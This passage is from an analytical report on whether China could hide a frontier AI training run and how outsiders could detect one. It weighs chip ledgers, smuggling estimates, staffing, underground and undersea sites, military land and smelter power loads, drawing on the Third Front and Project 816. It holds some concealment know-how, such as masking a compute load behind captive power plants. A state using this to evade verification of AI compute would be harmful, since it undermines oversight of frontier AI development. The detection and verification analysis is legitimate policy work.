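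Instruments near the site can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these instruments as tools for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to know where to put them. They could be more useful for underground halls, which satellites can't see into, although dampening the vibrations could defeat them.

Electricity use is most visible to the company that supplies it. Most customers use less at night, but a data center draws almost the same amount all day. A constant load narrows the search but doesn't prove that the customer is a data center, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Some were as large as 500 MW, so an American utility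 that saw a constant load of that size could not assume it came from an AI cluster.

In China, the utility's records would be far more useful to Beijing than to Washington, because foreign observers can see power lines, transformers and generating plant but learn how much power a site uses only if someone leaks or steals the bills. The equipment can still be revealing. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15. Foreign aircraft would not have such access to a Chinese site, but good satellite images can also show rows of turbines with tall exhaust stacks.

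*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a fast power meter at a data center can distinguish synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, from ordinary inference. A foreign government would need inspectors or an agent to get the meter into the building.

Network traffic reveals even less to outsiders when the whole run is at one site. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but over cables inside the building. Outside traffic is mainly occasional downloads and copies of the model, and an owner can disconnect the training network entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider signals intelligence, the interception of communications, a weak way to detect a run of any size if the owner is careful. If the run spans several sites, model updates have to travel between them, and telecom carrier staff may notice the new links.

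The internal network also leaves a trail of purchases. Teague and colleagues describe a design in which 8,192 chips need 292 large network switches. At the same ratio, half a million chips would need about 18,000, and a network that big would probably need extra layers of switches. Huawei makes its own network equipment, so the orders might never leave the company, but they would still be large enough for its suppliers to notice.

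### The chips as a ledger

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track AI chips as well as data centers, because they expect some worrying data centers to escape detection. To track chips, analysts add up what factories have made and importers have brought in, subtract the chips whose owners or locations they know, and ask where the rest could be.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The example run's half a million chips would fall below it.

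The ceiling is less useful for a pooled run, which takes chips from owners already listed in the ledger. If the state borrowed 50,000 chips from ByteDance, the ledger would still list them under ByteDance's name. Even when the ledger shows that China has enough chips for the run, it can't show whether their owners still control them.

Knowing where the chips are would help more than knowing who bought them, and the public is learning more about their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's directory of large data centers covered 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, so coverage of China is probably lower. Horinger, the best-studied Chinese site, had received only about 11% of Huawei's stock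 of 910C chips by August. Hundreds of thousands of others are in China at locations that aren't publicly known, and most of them are probably doing ordinary work in places that nobody has tried to hide.

#### Chips made in China

Most of the world's AI chips pass through the Taiwanese company TSMC, and Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of the high-speed memory the chips need. Investigators with access to these companies' records could track a large share of world production.

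Outsiders have to infer how many chips are made and packaged on the mainland from machinery, imported materials, company statements and chip counts in known data centers. The Chinese part of the worldwide ledger already looks incomplete. Cottier and Bye put Huawei's sales of the older 910B at 600,000 by the end of March 2026. Adding the 907,000 910Cs brings Huawei's total to about 1.5 million, well above the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten list for all of China. Different cut-off dates or counting rules might explain part of the gap.

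ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese-made chips is 540,000 H100e wide, which is more than the 380,000 the example run needs. Beijing could therefore take all of the run's chips straight from the factory, and foreign estimates of the national total might not change enough for anyone to notice. Huawei's customers would notice sooner because their orders would arrive late.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. One of the two calculations behind this range starts from chips that went missing from legal supply chains. Public allegations by the end of 2025 added up to nearly 300,000 H100e. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. In another, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a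 Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at the company's sites.

Epoch AI then adjusted for allegations that may be false, chips that may never have reached China, and smuggling that nobody caught. The last adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, with a median of 25%. A 10% detection rate would mean eight times as much total smuggling as an 80% rate.

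The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the chips each one handles. Reporters can count sellers because China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. This approach gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, while the one based on missing chips gives about 530,000. The two are close enough to suggest that the total is roughly right, but the width of the range is still more than three times the size of the example run.

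A state buyer might also leave different evidence from the smugglers in these counts. Epoch AI assumes that between 57% and 96% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters could find. An agency that used its own front companies would bypass those sellers. American investigators looking for missing servers abroad could still discover its purchases, even while the market inside China looked unchanged.

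Trade records show only a small share of the shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, enough for about 430 chips at the prices in the Supermicro case.

The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed making owners outside the United States periodically prove that their chips are not in China. Failed checks would show which chips had gone missing and who had last held them. The checks would do nothing about chips already smuggled or Huawei's own chips, which would probably make up most of a pooled run.

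#### How much could stay off the books

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of a shared ledger (an 80% range), according to a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that Beijing starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States and leaves no unambiguous evidence. In a corresponding estimate, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because large sites are hard to hide and suppliers have customer records.

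The example run would fit inside that range. Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100e at about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. If the stock has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it is now about 70 million, and the run would need roughly 0.5% of it. The estimate also assumes that each government lets the other audit its chip companies and factories. No such agreement exists, so Beijing could probably hide more chips today.

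### Paperwork

Chinese institutions often publish documents that foreign analysts would expect them to keep private. Bloomberg found permit documents for 39 planned data centers in which the operators named the restricted Nvidia chips they meant to install. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the projects would need more than 14,000 servers. The 115,000 chips would supply about 30% of the computing power in the example run, but the permits don't show whether the operators obtained them.

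Even the armed forces publish procurement documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related ones that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. Such documents can be very specific. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes a cybersecurity unit that asked for servers with Nvidia A100 chips to run a password-cracking program.

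These documents show that purchases can appear in public records even when they involve restricted chips or military buyers. They are weaker evidence about a run that the leadership wants to hide, because the most sensitive purchases may never go through public tender. But a pooled run would also require many ordinary purchases, such as transformers, pipes, catering and security guards. Local offices would handle some of these under their normal rules, and might not know there was anything to hide.

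Small sites produce fewer documents because they need fewer permits. Their contracts are also smaller, and a purchase of 100 chips doesn't stand out among thousands of others. But if one office bought everything for a hundred small sites, its contracts could link the sites even if satellite images couldn't.

### The people involved

Nobody has published a headcount for a project like this, so the estimates below are rough and rest on simple assumptions. They compare a training run for which the state moves the chips into existing buildings with one for which it builds new halls.

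| Group | Existing buildings | New buildings | What most of them would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and installers | 700–1,500 | 5,000–10,000 | Where the site is and that it holds computers |
| Operators and guards | 500–1,000 | 500–1,000 | The location and how hard the machines are working |
| Engineers and researchers | 200–500 | 200–500 | That a large model is in training |
| Suppliers, chip owners and officials | 300–1,000 | 500–1,500 | One part of the arrangement, or for a few officials all of it |
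| Total | 1,700–4,000 | 6,200–13,000 | |

The figure for builders assumes 400 to 800 workers on each of thirteen halls the size of Horinger's. The low figure for existing buildings assumes that crews of four install the 21,000 racks, with each crew installing two a day. That is 10,500 crew-days of work, so finishing in two months would take about 175 crews, or 700 people. Most of this work would be unnecessary if the chips stayed where their owners had put them.

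Operators are harder to do without. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, half a million chips would have one about every six minutes. Software can deal with some of these, but others need technicians to reseat loose connectors, clean optical fibres or replace failed parts. If half the interruptions need two people for two hours, repairs alone would take about 60 eight-hour shifts a day. The site also needs staff for power, cooling and security.

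The number of engineers and researchers is the least certain figure, but a few hundred is plausible for a team that prepares data, writes the training software, watches the run and tests the model. The state could probably not shrink this team much without making the model worse, and its members would know the most important secret.

A builder's photograph could expose a site, and a researcher might describe the model in detail without knowing where its chips are. Only a few planners, network engineers and senior officials would need to know that all the sites belong to one project. Strict separation between groups would therefore hide the project as a whole better than it would hide any single part. It would also slow the work, because engineers tracing a fault often need to know what is happening at the other end of the link.

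*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways to check what a country is doing with its AI chips, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They judge that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Interviews depend on whether people can lie without being caught, and the government must let its staff talk to foreign inspectors. If China trained a model in secret with no agreement in force, only intelligence work could start without Beijing's consent.

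Job records can also reveal a project, but more slowly. A project that needs specialists in large training clusters has to advertise for them, take them from companies or order institutes to release them. These moves change company web pages, conference lists and professional profiles. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include protection for whistleblowers, but only two suggest monitoring where researchers work.

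Gaps in publication have exposed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably working on a bomb. Nuclear physics was then a small field in which nearly everyone published. AI researchers, by contrast, change companies frequently and often stop publishing when they do, so one researcher's silence is weak evidence of a secret programme. It would be harder to explain why thirty researchers from the same few laboratories had all stopped publishing within three months.

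The risk also grows with time. Thousands of builders would know about a new site for two years before training began, and they would then move on to other jobs. A run in existing buildings might need secrecy for only five or six months, including about a month at each end to move the chips, and would involve perhaps a third as many people. But it would depend more on the companies that gave up their chips. Their managers would have to explain to staff and customers why so much computing power had suddenly become unavailable.

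## Military, underground and undersea sites

Commercial data centers have customers, neighbours and staff who may talk. The state could avoid most of them by putting the chips on a military base, inside a mountain or on the seabed, where it controls access. China moved a large part of its industry into the mountains in the 1960s and 1970s for much the same reason, and historians and economists have since worked out much of what that cost.

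### The Third Front

In April 1964 China's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Mao Zedong proposed building a second industrial base far inland. *Mao's Third Front*, by the historian Covell Meyskens, describes how other leaders hesitated until August, when the United States bombed North Vietnam and a war with China looked possible. The campaign was called the *Third Front*, after a military term for the deep interior.

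*Industrialization from Scratch* (2017), by the economists Fan and Zou, quotes a rule that plants were to be "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves". Planners also needed to get heavy machinery in, so they chose rugged country within reach of existing railways. The Third Front region had 13% of the large and medium factories that China founded before 1964 and 32% of those it founded between 1964 and 1978.

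China's Third Front campaign took about 40% of the national construction budget between 1964 and 1980, Meyskens writes in *The Third Front Campaign*. Roughly 15 million people worked on it, and nearly 400 state enterprises moved from coastal cities to mountain sites.

Little information about the Third Front got out, despite its size. The words "Third Front construction" first appeared in the People's Daily in January 1978, near the end of an article about a man who had fought a factory fire. Newspapers had written about individual projects for years without mentioning that they were part of one programme. The economist Barry Naughton came across the term in 1982 in the library of Wuhan University, soon after the ban on mentioning it ended. As Naughton recalls in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years*, he copied every reference to a Third Front firm onto an index card. He left China with more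 than a hundred cards, enough for the first serious article on the whole programme.

The link between the sites stayed out of print for almost fourteen years, although many of the sites themselves were mentioned in print during that time. That is encouraging for a government that wants to hide a pooled run, but conditions were unusually good for secrecy. Few Chinese people could travel abroad or talk freely to foreigners, and nobody had a phone with a camera. Accounts differ on how well the secret held inside the country. Meyskens thinks most people could have told an inquirer nothing, while Naughton believes nearly everyone knew the general story from personal experience. The public record doesn't show how much American intelligence had worked out.

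#### What the mountains cost

China built the Third Front to prepare for war, but much of it was finished after relations with the United States had improved and the danger had receded. Its railways needed thousands of bridges and thousands of tunnels to cross mountain ranges, and workers finished only one major line before 1970. More than half of the major lines began running only after 1973, according to Meyskens's *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (2015). Rushing the work added to the delays, because crews built badly and then needed years for repairs.

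Hidden sites were also awkward to supply. Planners often routed main railway lines some distance from the factories they served, including the Panzhihua and Shuicheng steelworks, so they had to build extra roads and branch lines to reach them. A bearing factory 80 km from Tianshui turned out to have contaminated water, so lorries had to bring in its drinking water from then on, according to a note in Naughton's *The Third Front* (China Quarterly, 1988).

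Many plants produced nothing, and others assembled small batches by hand. The ironworks at Jiuquan made 620,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tonnes of steel. A 1984 State Council report found 48% of Third Front projects worth developing further. Meyskens writes that the other 52% were abandoned, which may be too strong, since a plant that isn't worth developing further can still keep running.

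Some of the better enterprises eventually left. The No. 2 Auto Works had received some of China's best machinery and workers, but its workshops were scattered among mountain valleys in Hubei and produced very few trucks there. The whole enterprise later moved to Wuhan. A military electronics complex in Guizhou moved many of its firms to the suburbs of the provincial capital and some of its operations to Shenzhen. In *Ordinary Life within an Extraordinary Project*, Kendall (2025) interviewed former workers from the Guizhou factories, including a local recruit who would gladly have taken a job in Beijing but never had the chance.

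Naughton concluded in 1988 that the Third Front did more lasting damage to China's economy than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. But Fan and Zou found that it helped the places that received the plants. A rise of one percentage point in Third Front factories' share of local jobs in 1985 led to a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the private manufacturing share in 2004. Because the region was much less productive than the rest of the country, they conclude that these local gains probably came with a loss of national output.

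Meyskens objects that output is the wrong test because the leadership was trying to survive a war. No invasion came, so nobody can say how the hidden factories would have performed in one. This defence doesn't apply to a pooled run, whose whole purpose is to produce something within months. A site that protected the chips but left them idle or short of power would defeat that purpose.

The campaign also took skilled workers who were scarce. Naughton points out that elite workers competed for places at No. 2, so the number of workers there understates what the country gave up to staff it. A pooled run would also need elite workers, and would draw them from a much smaller group. The Third Front's recruiters rejected anyone with foreign contacts, and a similar rule today would exclude many of the AI researchers the project most needed.

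### The 816 plant

The best-documented underground site from this period is a nuclear plant called Project 816, in Jianzi Mountain near the town of Baitao, in what is now Chongqing's Fuling District. The government approved it in 1966, and soldiers began digging in 1967. It was meant to hold reactors for making plutonium and apparently also a plant for separating the plutonium from spent fuel.

*Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (Open Source Center, 2010) translates local television reports that gave the site's dimensions after it opened to visitors. More than 20,000 army engineers dug around the clock for eight years, and over 60,000 people took part in all. They removed 1.51 million cubic metres of rock and built 21 km of roads, tunnels and passages with 19 entrances. The largest space is almost 80 metres high and has nine storeys. The rock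 over the most important rooms is about 150 metres thick.

Beijing stopped the project in 1984, after spending 740 million yuan. By then the plant was 85% complete, with 60% of the equipment in place, but no reactor ever ran. A local company used parts of the tunnels as a warehouse.

China succeeded in keeping 816 secret. The town of Baitao was missing from Chinese maps for decades, according to iChongqing, a local news site. Specialists abroad knew of two Chinese plutonium complexes, at Jiuquan and Guangyuan. *Project 816* (Zhang and Podvig, 2010) reports that the third had never appeared publicly until it became a tourist attraction in April 2010. China had declassified it seven or eight years earlier, according to *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Even after it opened, the staff turned away foreigners and cameras.

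But the cave was never finished, so China never had to hide what would have been hardest to hide, the large amount of heat that working reactors would have put into the Wu River year after year. The case is good evidence that China could once dig an enormous hole without the outside public learning of it, but much weaker evidence that it could run a large industrial process inside one unnoticed.

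### Tencent's data center in a hill

Computers can run underground. The internet company Tencent has a data center in Guizhou province, Qixing (Seven Stars), with more than 30,000 square metres of floor space inside a 100-metre-high hill. Builders combined natural caves with new tunnels. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes five entrances about 15 metres high, each divided into two floors and closed by a heavy metal gate. Outside air is supposed to cool the site for 70% of the year.

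Tencent publicized the project, first hinting at it with an April Fool's joke about a goose farm run by artificial intelligence. State television later broadcast footage of the construction. The company wanted a safe place for its most important data, and it benefited from the publicity.

The center covers about 50 hectares and has room for 300,000 servers, but only a sixth of them are in the tunnels inside the hill, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). If an ordinary server draws about 400 watts, those 50,000 servers draw around 20 MW. The example run would give off nearly fifty times as much heat.

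Training also needs more staff than data storage. SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the tunnels need no day-to-day staff, which is realistic for stored data because a failed machine can wait for a replacement. Half a million chips training one model would need technicians around the clock. They could work in a tunnel, though, and reach it as easily as a warehouse.

### Digging a hall for the example run

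An underground site for 500,000 Ascend 910C chips might need about 125,000 square metres, four times the floor space in Tencent's hill. The chips fill about 21,000 racks, each taking up roughly 3 square metres including aisle space, so the computer halls alone would need about 63,000 square metres. Transformers, batteries, pumps, workshops and corridors might need as much again.

Tencent's tunnels have about 7.5 metres of height per floor. At that height, and with a quarter more volume for access and ventilation tunnels, the builders would have to remove about 1.2 million cubic metres of rock, four fifths of what the army dug out at 816.

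| Quantity | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 125,000 m² | 3 m² per rack, doubled for plant and corridors |
| Solid rock removed | 1.2 million m³ | 7.5 m per floor, plus a quarter |
| Broken rock to dispose of | 1.8 million m³ | Rock swells by half when broken |
| Digging time at 816's pace | 6.4 years | 1.51 million m³ in eight years |
| Digging time with modern rigs | About 18 months | Ten crews, each removing 350 m³ a day |
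| Digging cost | $0.1–1.2 billion | $100–1,000 per m³ |

At 816, each soldier removed only about 9 cubic metres a year, so the old pace is a poor guide to what China could do now. The faster estimate assumes that a crew with a modern drilling rig advances 3.5 metres a day across a face of 100 square metres, which is reasonable for good rock. Ten such crews would finish the main excavation in just under a year. They couldn't all start until the access tunnels to the ten faces were dug, which might take six months, though that figure is a guess. Bad rock or flooding could easily double the total time.

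The cost range is wide because prices depend on the rock and on how much concrete and steel it needs. Even at the top of the range, digging would add only 4% to the roughly $30 billion that the chips, buildings and equipment would cost without concealment, so the cost would not deter a government that had already decided to gather the chips.

Time is the bigger problem, because a mountain hall needs 18 months of digging before anyone can install much. At their recent growth rate, the largest training runs would become about eleven times larger in that time. Beijing could avoid the delay by using existing caverns, such as old Third Front works, air-raid shelters or mines. The 816 site is large enough in theory. But such places were built for other purposes, and few are likely to have the power supply or cooling that AI chips need.

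### Getting the heat out

Almost all of the example run's 0.94 GW of heat would have to leave the mountain in air or water, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb much of it. In 90 days, only the first few metres of rock behind the tunnel walls would warm up. If the walls stayed 20 degrees hotter than the surrounding rock for the entire run, the rock would absorb less than 1% of the heat.

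Air carries little heat. A cubic metre removes about 18 kilojoules if it warms by 15 degrees, so the halls would need around 52,000 cubic metres every second. The entrance where the television reporter stood at 816 is nearly 7 metres wide and 12 to 13 metres high. If all 19 entrances are that size, and half draw air in while the others blow it out at 5 metres a second, they would remove about 75 MW of heat, or 8% of the cooling the run needs. Outside air is enough to cool Tencent's storage servers for most of the year because they produce much less heat.

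Water works much better. Evaporating it would take 25 to 31 large cooling towers, which would have to stand in the open and would use roughly 30,000 cubic metres of water a day. Alternatively, the site could pump cold water from a river through the mountain and return it warm. If the water warms by 10 degrees, this takes 22 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool about every two minutes. The designers of 816 chose a site beside a large river because it also needed cooling water.

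A river carrying 1,500 cubic metres a second would warm by only about 0.15 degrees once the warm water had mixed in. The temperature difference would be far larger near the outlet and would persist through the winter. Teague and colleagues mention that satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km. That station, however, is several times larger than the example run and releases its water at the surface.

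Building a data center inside a mountain hides the server racks but leaves the cooling equipment outside, where analysts look first. Thirty cooling towers beside a hillside with no factory would be a stronger clue to a hidden data center than the same towers beside a warehouse.

A 0.94 GW load also needs high-voltage lines and a large substation, or its own power station. Putting the generators inside the mountain would make the heat problem much worse, because a plant that turns half its fuel's energy into electricity releases the other half as heat.

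The spoil would be easy to spot during the digging. The 1.8 million cubic metres of broken rock would cover 18 hectares, about 25 football pitches, if piled ten metres deep. Lorries carrying 15 cubic metres each would make 120,000 trips, or one every four minutes, day and night, for most of a year. The access road would have to carry that traffic and later transformers weighing hundreds of tonnes.

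None of this proves that a data center is inside. China regularly digs tunnels for railways, roads, mines and hydropower, and Teague and colleagues expect a state to pass off an underground data center as one of these projects. The disguise would be most convincing during construction, because a finished railway tunnel carries trains and doesn't need a gigawatt of power or large amounts of cooling water.

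Chips beneath 150 metres of rock would be very hard to bomb, even if the site were discovered. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, observed in a 1999 report that many countries had moved important sites underground after precision weapons proved effective in the 1991 Gulf War. But an attacker could still stop the training by hitting the substation, power lines and water intakes, which would remain exposed. The rock wouldn't protect the run from a cyberattack either.

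### Military land as cover

A military base already has fences and guards, and nobody expects the armed forces to explain a new building there. Soldiers are used to keeping secrets and can go to prison for revealing them. If the chips were on a base, outsiders would know that something was there but would have trouble finding out what it was used for.

Headquarters have their own servers, backup generators and cooling plant, so 20 MW of computing might not seem strange at a large one, but 0.94 GW is more than any ordinary headquarters needs.

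The disadvantage is that foreign intelligence services already watch these places. Analysts give a large new military site near the capital priority over an industrial park in Inner Mongolia, which is one of hundreds. Governments have also found military sites that their owners buried and tried to hide, including Iran's enrichment plant near Qom. In a crisis, a data center that shares a base with a command post is a more obvious target than one that serves civilians.

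#### The complex southwest of Beijing

Only one Chinese site has attracted public speculation of this kind, a military complex about 30 km southwest of Beijing. The Financial Times reported on it in January 2025, using satellite images and interviews with American officials. According to El Cronista's Spanish version of the report, *China está construyendo un complejo militar diez veces más grande*, the site covers about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres), and US intelligence believes it will be a wartime command centre much larger than the Pentagon.

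The images showed deep excavations and at least 100 cranes working across 5 square kilometres, as Asia Times relayed. Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the newspaper that there might be several underground facilities linked by passages. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) repeated the comment. Guards keep people away, and drones and photography are banned, according to AsiaNews (2025).

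*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a post in Joe Webster's own newsletter, suggests that the complex could conceal a data center campus for training AGI. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, argues that the complex's stated purpose would justify the heavy security, that the site has ample room to expand, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

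He also says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there. He looked for the usual signs in what he calls a preliminary and non-specialist review. He adds that a government with a secret AGI programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it applies equally to every large site in China, so it doesn't make this one more likely to house such a programme.

The argument about the lake weakens his case. A lake's surface sheds roughly 30 to 40 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. To shed 0.94 GW with a rise of 10 degrees, the lake would have to cover 2 to 3 square kilometres, up to half the size of the military site. A lake that warm would stay free of ice through a Beijing winter and would be one of the easiest things in the region for a thermal satellite to detect.

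A simpler explanation for the digging is that China is building bunkers for commanders. This fits everything in the Financial Times report, and China has prepared for war under the hills west of the capital since the 1960s. Meyskens found documents in Beijing's archives showing that the designers of the first subway line planned a passage from government headquarters and extended the line into the western mountains so that leaders could escape by rail. There is enough land for a hidden training site, but so far nothing else points to one.

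The case shows that restricting a site does little to hide it. Within a week of the newspaper report, people around the world knew the site's location, size and suspected purpose, even though photography is forbidden there. American analysts would probably notice early if a gigawatt substation or a row of cooling towers appeared there.

### On the seabed

An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, connected to land by a cable that carries power and data. Seawater removes the heat, so the site needs no cooling towers. When Microsoft tested the idea at a depth of 11 metres in Project Natick, cooling used only 3% of the facility's power.

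China has the only commercial operator of undersea data centers, Highlander. The company has placed modules of about 400 servers each off the island of Hainan and eventually wants 100 of them. In May 2026 it also opened a partly above-water site near Shanghai that takes most of its power from an offshore wind farm. The site was running at 2.3 MW, against a planned 24 MW.

In September 2026 Teague and colleagues published the first serious study of whether a state could hide a frontier training run this way. They considered a run using 100,000 H100e, about a quarter of the computing power in the example run. It would need about 150 MW, or up to 200 MW with newer, denser hardware. Existing submarine power cables can carry several times as much.

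The run would need 75 to 100 capsules at 2 MW each, or twice as many at 1 MW. Nobody has yet demonstrated a 2 MW underwater capsule. The group would cover 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. The example run's Huawei chips would need about 375 of the 2 MW capsules.

Repairs are the main obstacle to training AI undersea. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, with technicians on site to deal with them. A cluster of 100,000 of the chips Meta used would have an interruption about every half hour. Many common repairs must be done by hand, and with present designs a crew has to lift the entire capsule to replace one part. The American company Subsea Cloud says it can do this in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated that at scale.

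In the second capsule of Microsoft's underwater data center project, Natick, fewer than 1% of 864 servers failed in two years. This was about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and no one was inside to bump the cables. The result may not apply to AI training, because the capsule held ordinary servers without AI chips, and they weren't all working on one calculation. Nitrogen also does little to prevent faults in optical links. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

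A state could install spare chips and accept the losses. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips would have about 4,300 interruptions at Meta's rate. If one in ten interruptions permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would lose 3.4% of its chips. If half did, it would lose 17%. A determined government could bear either loss. But the estimate doesn't account for the network, where one dead switch can cut off many healthy servers and connections can repeatedly fail and recover. Teague and colleagues think that adding enough redundancy to cope with all this would cause a severe delay.

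The distances between capsules add to the difficulty. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres, and the usual short-range optical cables about 50. A square grid of 100 capsules spaced 30 metres apart is 270 metres across, so many links would need longer-range equipment, which has more parts that can fail where nobody can reach them.

Once operating, the capsules would be hard to find. Satellites can't see them, and in open coastal water the warming at the surface would probably be indistinguishable from natural temperature changes. The transformers would hum, but more quietly than an offshore wind turbine. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device would have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect the hum, usually inside China's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same kind of hum, so a foreign navy that heard it would still need to send an underwater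 vehicle to look.

An undersea site is most visible while it is being installed. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the site's capsules would probably come from the same few shipyards, which satellites already watch. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can detect a ship that has switched off its transmitter. If the site needed frequent repairs, ships would keep returning to a stretch of water with nothing marked on the chart.

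China could explain such traffic more plausibly than most countries because it builds many offshore wind farms. Highlander's site near Shanghai shows that a data center can share a wind farm's cables. A monitor who began watching only after the cable was laid might see nothing unusual.

An undersea site would also be vulnerable to sabotage if a rival found it. The rival could end the training run by cutting the power cable, and might never have to admit doing so. After explosions destroyed parts of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, no one could quickly establish who was responsible.

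Teague and colleagues conclude that an undersea site makes sense only for a state that cares about concealment far more than cost or speed. They consider a mine or an excavated cavern easier, mainly because technicians can walk in. An ordinary industrial building on land is easier still, since the racks can arrive in normal shipments and people going to work there don't raise suspicion.

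## Hiding the power load among industrial users

Some Chinese factories already use as much electricity as the example run would, day and night, all year. The state could put the chips beside or inside one of them, so that anyone who saw the power lines would assume the electricity was being used to make metal. A mountain or a military base would hide the racks but, unlike a factory, it would not explain the 0.94 GW load.

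### A smelter's worth of power

Aluminium smelting is the closest industrial match for the power load of AI training. A smelter passes a strong current through rows of cells, called potlines, that hold alumina dissolved in molten salt. Each tonne of metal takes about 13.5 MWh, so a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses 6.75 TWh, an average of 770 MW.

The example run's IT power of 0.75 GW is almost the same. Its total load of 0.94 GW would be enough to make 610,000 tonnes a year, or about 150,000 tonnes over the 90 days of the run.

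An open project in Inner Mongolia supports the power estimate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects that the campus, whose chips may belong to ByteDance, will hold Ascend 910C chips equivalent to 388,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI expects these chips to need 700 MW of IT power.

China's aluminium smelters together used almost 500 TWh of electricity in 2019, according to Ember's *As aluminium surges in China, so do carbon emissions* (2021). That is an average of about 57 GW, and the example run would add 1.6% to it.

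### Captive power plants

Many smelters generate their own electricity in *captive power plants*, which are owned by an industrial user and mainly serve that user. China had 142 GW of coal-fired captive plants at the end of 2017, about as much capacity as all of France's power plants combined, according to IHS Markit's *The End of Cheap Electricity* (2018). Captive plants made up 49% of coal capacity in Xinjiang and 30% in Shandong.

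Wood Mackenzie explains that the plants are concentrated because companies used to choose smelter sites partly by where they could get permission to build a power plant. Ember counted 47 GW of older, less efficient coal plants that served aluminium production in early 2021. More than 17 GW of that belonged to one company, Weiqiao, based in Shandong.

| Province | Captive coal capacity for aluminium | Example run as a share of it |
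|---|---|---|
| Shandong | More than 21 GW | About 4% |
| Xinjiang | 6.1 GW | 15% |
| Inner Mongolia | 4.7 GW | 20% |
| Ningxia | 3.8 GW | 25% |
| Henan | 3.8 GW | 25% |

When a smelter buys power from the grid, the grid company meters it and sends a bill. A captive plant can send power straight to the factory next door, and the owner's employees measure it. An Ember analyst quoted by AlCircle, an aluminium trade publication, said smelters generate around 65% of the electricity they use. National statistics are supposed to include this power, but they depend on what the owners report.

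China's central government has struggled to control these plants. In an article for Dialogue Earth, Slater describes large aluminium companies that used captive power to flout environmental and energy rules. SMM's *Chinese Authorities to Examine Captive Power Plants at Aluminum Smelters* (2017) reports that the central government ordered on-site checks of smelters' captive plants in six provinces that year. Those inspectors had more information than a foreign analyst can get from the published figures.

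The fuel is harder to hide. A plant supplying the example run would burn about 9,000 tonnes of coal a day, assuming 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. Coal deliveries would stay the same if the chips replaced a smelter that used the same amount of power, but they would have to double if the smelter kept running.

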